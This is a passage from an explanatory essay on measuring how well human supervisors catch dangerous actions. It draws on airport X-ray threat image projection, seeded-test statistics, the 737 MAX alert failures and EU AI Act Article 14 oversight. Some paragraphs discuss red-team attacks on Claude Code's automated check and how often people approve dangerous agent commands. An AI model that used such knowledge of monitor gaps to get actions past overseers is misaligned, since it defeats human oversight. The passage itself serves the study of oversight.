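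A recording doesn't change in response to the supervisor's actions. If the supervisor closes a valve that stayed open in the recording, the rest of the data no longer apply, and the test has to stop or continue in a simulator.

Engineers can also tune their software to the incidents they know about, so testers should withhold some incidents until the end. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did this when testing the automated check in Claude Code with artificial attacks. It gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks to learn from and kept another set secret. On the secret set, the improved check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. If the original check missed 12 percent of the secret set, as it did of both sets combined, the improved check caught an additional 6 percent or so of all attacks in the set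 and newly missed nearly 2 percent. Apollo would not have found the new misses if it had retested only the attacks that had previously succeeded.

### False weapons in real luggage

In a seeded test, a tester inserts a known fault or dangerous item to see whether the supervisor notices it. The idea is older than airport X-ray screening. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* traces it to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

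Airports use threat image projection, which adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's harmless bag. Typically 1 to 4 percent of bags get one. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. They first asked how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, with the rest due to chance. If a test has reliability r, one that is k times as long has reliability

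kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. The researchers estimated that reaching 0.9, the ideal for decisions about individuals, would take 357 images. By the last half-year, reaching 0.9 would have taken 728 images, more than any screener had seen, because most screeners' scores were so high that they differed little.

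This matters because the EU requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize people for their scores. If the threshold is 75 percent, a screener who detects 80 percent of the images on average will still fall below it by chance in about 9 percent of 100-image tests.

The researchers then tested whether the scores predict how well screeners find real items. In nearly 1,200 covert tests, people working for the airport carried real prohibited items in their baggage, and screeners found 79 percent of them. For a screener who scored one standard deviation above average on the false images, the odds of finding the real item were almost 1.5 times as high, which would raise 79 percent to about 85. An earlier study by other researchers had found a correlation in one set of data and none in another, so this is the best evidence so far that the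 scores predict real detection. Screeners still scored higher on the false images than in the covert tests, so the scores overstate performance. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90 percent shouldn't be expected to find 90 percent of real threats.

### Side effects of the false images

Some of the images look false. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images. About a quarter had visible editing errors, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and about a quarter showed a scene nobody would plan, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A third had at least one of these faults. Errors appeared in 65 percent of the images of loose items in a tray, compared with 8 percent for items inside a bag. Screeners could learn to search for bad editing, which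 would raise their scores without improving security.

They may also come to recognize particular images. Average scores rose over the four years. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year, but Buser and colleagues still couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity.

Another difficulty is that tests can far outnumber real threats. At this airport, 2.9 percent of bags got a false image. If one bag in a million contained a real bomb, a bomb on the screen would be about 29,000 times as likely to be a test as to be real. Screeners must therefore respond to both in the same way, and they learn which it was only afterwards. But a screener who learns that the image was a test may assume the bag is safe, when it still needs checking.

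Frequent tests also change the performance they measure. They are meant partly to keep people alert by making targets less rare, so someone who scores well while being tested regularly may do worse once the tests stop. And the scores at this airport did not count false alarms, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would have scored 100 percent.

Even so, the scores can teach people things about the job that they wouldn't learn from real bombs. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners' detection began to decline after ten minutes when the workload was high, then fell faster as the shift went on. This finding is useful for deciding how often screeners should rotate.

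A company could similarly seed its approval prompts with test commands that do nothing if someone approves them. If one prompt in 50 is a test, an engineer who answers 40 prompts a day would need 125 working days to reach 100 tests. A team of 25 would reach 100 in a week, so the company could compare two prompt designs long before it could fairly rate one engineer.

### How many tests are enough

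Passing every test proves less than people tend to assume. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one that would produce it 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. A single miss raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

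| Tests | 95% upper limit with no misses | With one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

A supervisor who catches all 30 seeded faults in a training course may still miss one in ten real faults. If agents attempt 1,000 dangerous actions a year, ten could still get through despite a perfect score in 300 tests.

The tests also have to be independent and varied. Three hundred copies of the same deletion command are closer to one test than to 300. If the tests cover three kinds of danger, with 100 tests of each, the limit for each kind is 3 percent. Tests set no limit for a kind of danger they leave out, however many are run.

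When people miss many of the dangers, the uncertainty is easier to calculate. In the experiment where testers refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, the detection rate p was 13.6 percent, and its 95 percent interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n) = 13.6% ± 2.1%

The slightly more accurate Wilson method gives 11.6 to 15.8 percent. Neither interval allows for the difference between hired testers and engineers at work.

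Most studies have too few tests to show that one display is better than another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the miss rate from 40 to 30 percent, a researcher needs about 350 dangerous cases with each display. The study that compared two displays for a browser agent had 24 wrong answers for each, enough to detect a dramatic difference. It did not find one, but it could easily have missed a modest difference.

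### What laboratory tests leave out

People who volunteer for a study of alerts expect something to go wrong, and it usually does. In one of the alarm experiments, the gauge left its safe range in half of the trials. A supervisor at work may wait months for a real fault, and after that long will first suspect a broken sensor.

Experimental sessions are also too short for habits to form. Most experiments on alarms lasted an hour or two at most, while control-room staff have years to learn which alarms they can ignore, both from their own experience and from colleagues.

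The lack of real consequences could bias the results in either direction. A student who misses a fault loses only a few points, so may take less care than someone whose mistake could destroy a company's data. But the student may also be more willing to stop the work, because no manager is waiting for it to finish and stopping a simulated plant costs nothing. Expecting faults probably makes people look better than they are, and indifference makes them look worse, so nobody can correct a laboratory result simply by lowering the score.

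Laboratory tests are better for comparing designs than for predicting how many dangers people will miss at work. If two displays are tested under the same unrealistic conditions, the one that does better will often do better elsewhere too, although a new display may do well partly because it is new. Researchers can make the tests more realistic by recruiting people who do the job, beginning with hours of uneventful work, and not revealing when the fault will come. Even then, only tests that seed faults into live work can show how often people catch them there.

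### Aircraft alerts and the 737 MAX

US rules for airliners define three levels of alert. A warning requires pilots to notice and respond immediately, a caution requires them to notice immediately and respond later, and an advisory requires them to notice and perhaps respond later. Warnings and cautions must reach pilots through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. Pilots must be able to detect and understand alerts easily in all foreseeable conditions, including when several occur at once. The design must also minimize false and nuisance alerts.

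These requirements are sensible, but none of them includes a number. The rule on alerts doesn't specify what share of pilots must respond correctly, or how fast. For equipment, official guidance says that a failure that would be catastrophic should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Pilot response and equipment safety are connected, because a manufacturer can class a failure as less serious by assuming that pilots will deal with it.

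Boeing made such an assumption for the 737 MAX. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It used only one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, and 346 people died.

Boeing had tested pilots' responses to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator. But as the National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019, those tests reproduced the nose-down movement without the sensor failure behind it. The test pilots therefore didn't face the shaking control column and the conflicting speed and altitude alerts that the airline crews faced at the same time. Boeing assumed pilots would react within about four seconds, but according to the congressional committee that investigated the accidents, one of its test pilots had taken more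 than ten in a simulator in 2012.

Boeing meant every 737 MAX to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error made the alert work only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing found the error in 2017 and put off fixing it until a later software update. A simple seeded test, feeding in different values for the two sensors on a delivered aircraft without that display, would have exposed the error.

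The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts a failure can set off when they assess how pilots will respond, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) develop better methods for checking assumptions about those responses. A useful test therefore introduces the underlying fault and lets all its effects follow. Before the aircraft returned to service in 2020, the FAA required that the software compare both sensors and that the disagreement alert work on every aircraft.

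In December 2020, Congress also barred the FAA, starting two years later, from certifying a new airliner unless its alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped crews prioritize their actions. Two later versions of the 737 MAX missed the deadline. In 2022 Congress exempted them, but required a further check on the angle readings and a way for pilots to silence a false stall or overspeed warning. All these changes set requirements for the equipment, but none sets a minimum score for the pilots who use it.

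### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies the same approach to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

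The law doesn't require a person to approve every decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reads it as calling for someone who can intervene without taking part in each case. The paper argues that this may protect people better than a mandatory human step that has become a formality. That seems right, given how often people approve dangerous requests.

The AI Act's wording on automation bias is weaker than it first appears, because people can be aware of a bias without resisting it. Developers who knew of security problems with AI agents approved actions without close review more often than other developers did. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming the bias in the Act. An inspector can easily confirm that overseers have attended a course on the bias, but needs an experiment to establish that they rely on the system only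 when they should.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways testing could develop. In the first, an auditor with a checklist would confirm that the overseers have had training and that there is a stop button. This is cheap, but it doesn't show whether anyone would press the button in time. In the second, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers counted how many bad outputs they detected and correctly overrode. Such an experiment requires expertise, its results may not carry over to another workplace, and it might need repeating whenever the software or the staff changed. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist leaves doubt. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count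 as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its own was the best possible.

These rules do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but according to the Council of the EU's statement *Artificial Intelligence* (29 June 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. AI in machinery will come under separate rules.

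Many AI agents may escape Article 14 even then. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk, because that classification depends mainly on intended use. An agent that tidies a company's cloud storage could delete the company's customer database without having been subject to Article 14. They also consider the oversight provisions ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

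Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The German edition of the European draft on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. Its table of contents covers much of what matters for signals, including reaction time, overload, interventions triggered by alerts, and cases where a person can't intervene in real time. The section on testing for automation bias takes up less than a page, and no heading mentions a minimum detection rate. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), a draft international standard, offers guidance on oversight. *Human oversight guideline*, from Spain's AI agency AESIA, isn't legally binding and is meant to help companies until the European standards are ready.

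*Constitutive vs. Corrective* gives one reason for the lack of numbers, which is that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough" and the effectiveness of oversight depends on the technology, the person and the setting together. A regulator could still set a pass mark for a particular use, as the EU does for airport screeners, though a single mark for hospitals, banks and employers would make little sense. For example, it might require supervisors to stop nine in ten of the dangerous actions in a seeded test. A company could demonstrate that with 95 percent confidence if its staff missed no more than about 20 of 300. Someone other than the company would have to choose the 300, because the company could pick easy ones. The rule would also need to limit needless interventions, since a supervisor who stopped everything would otherwise pass.
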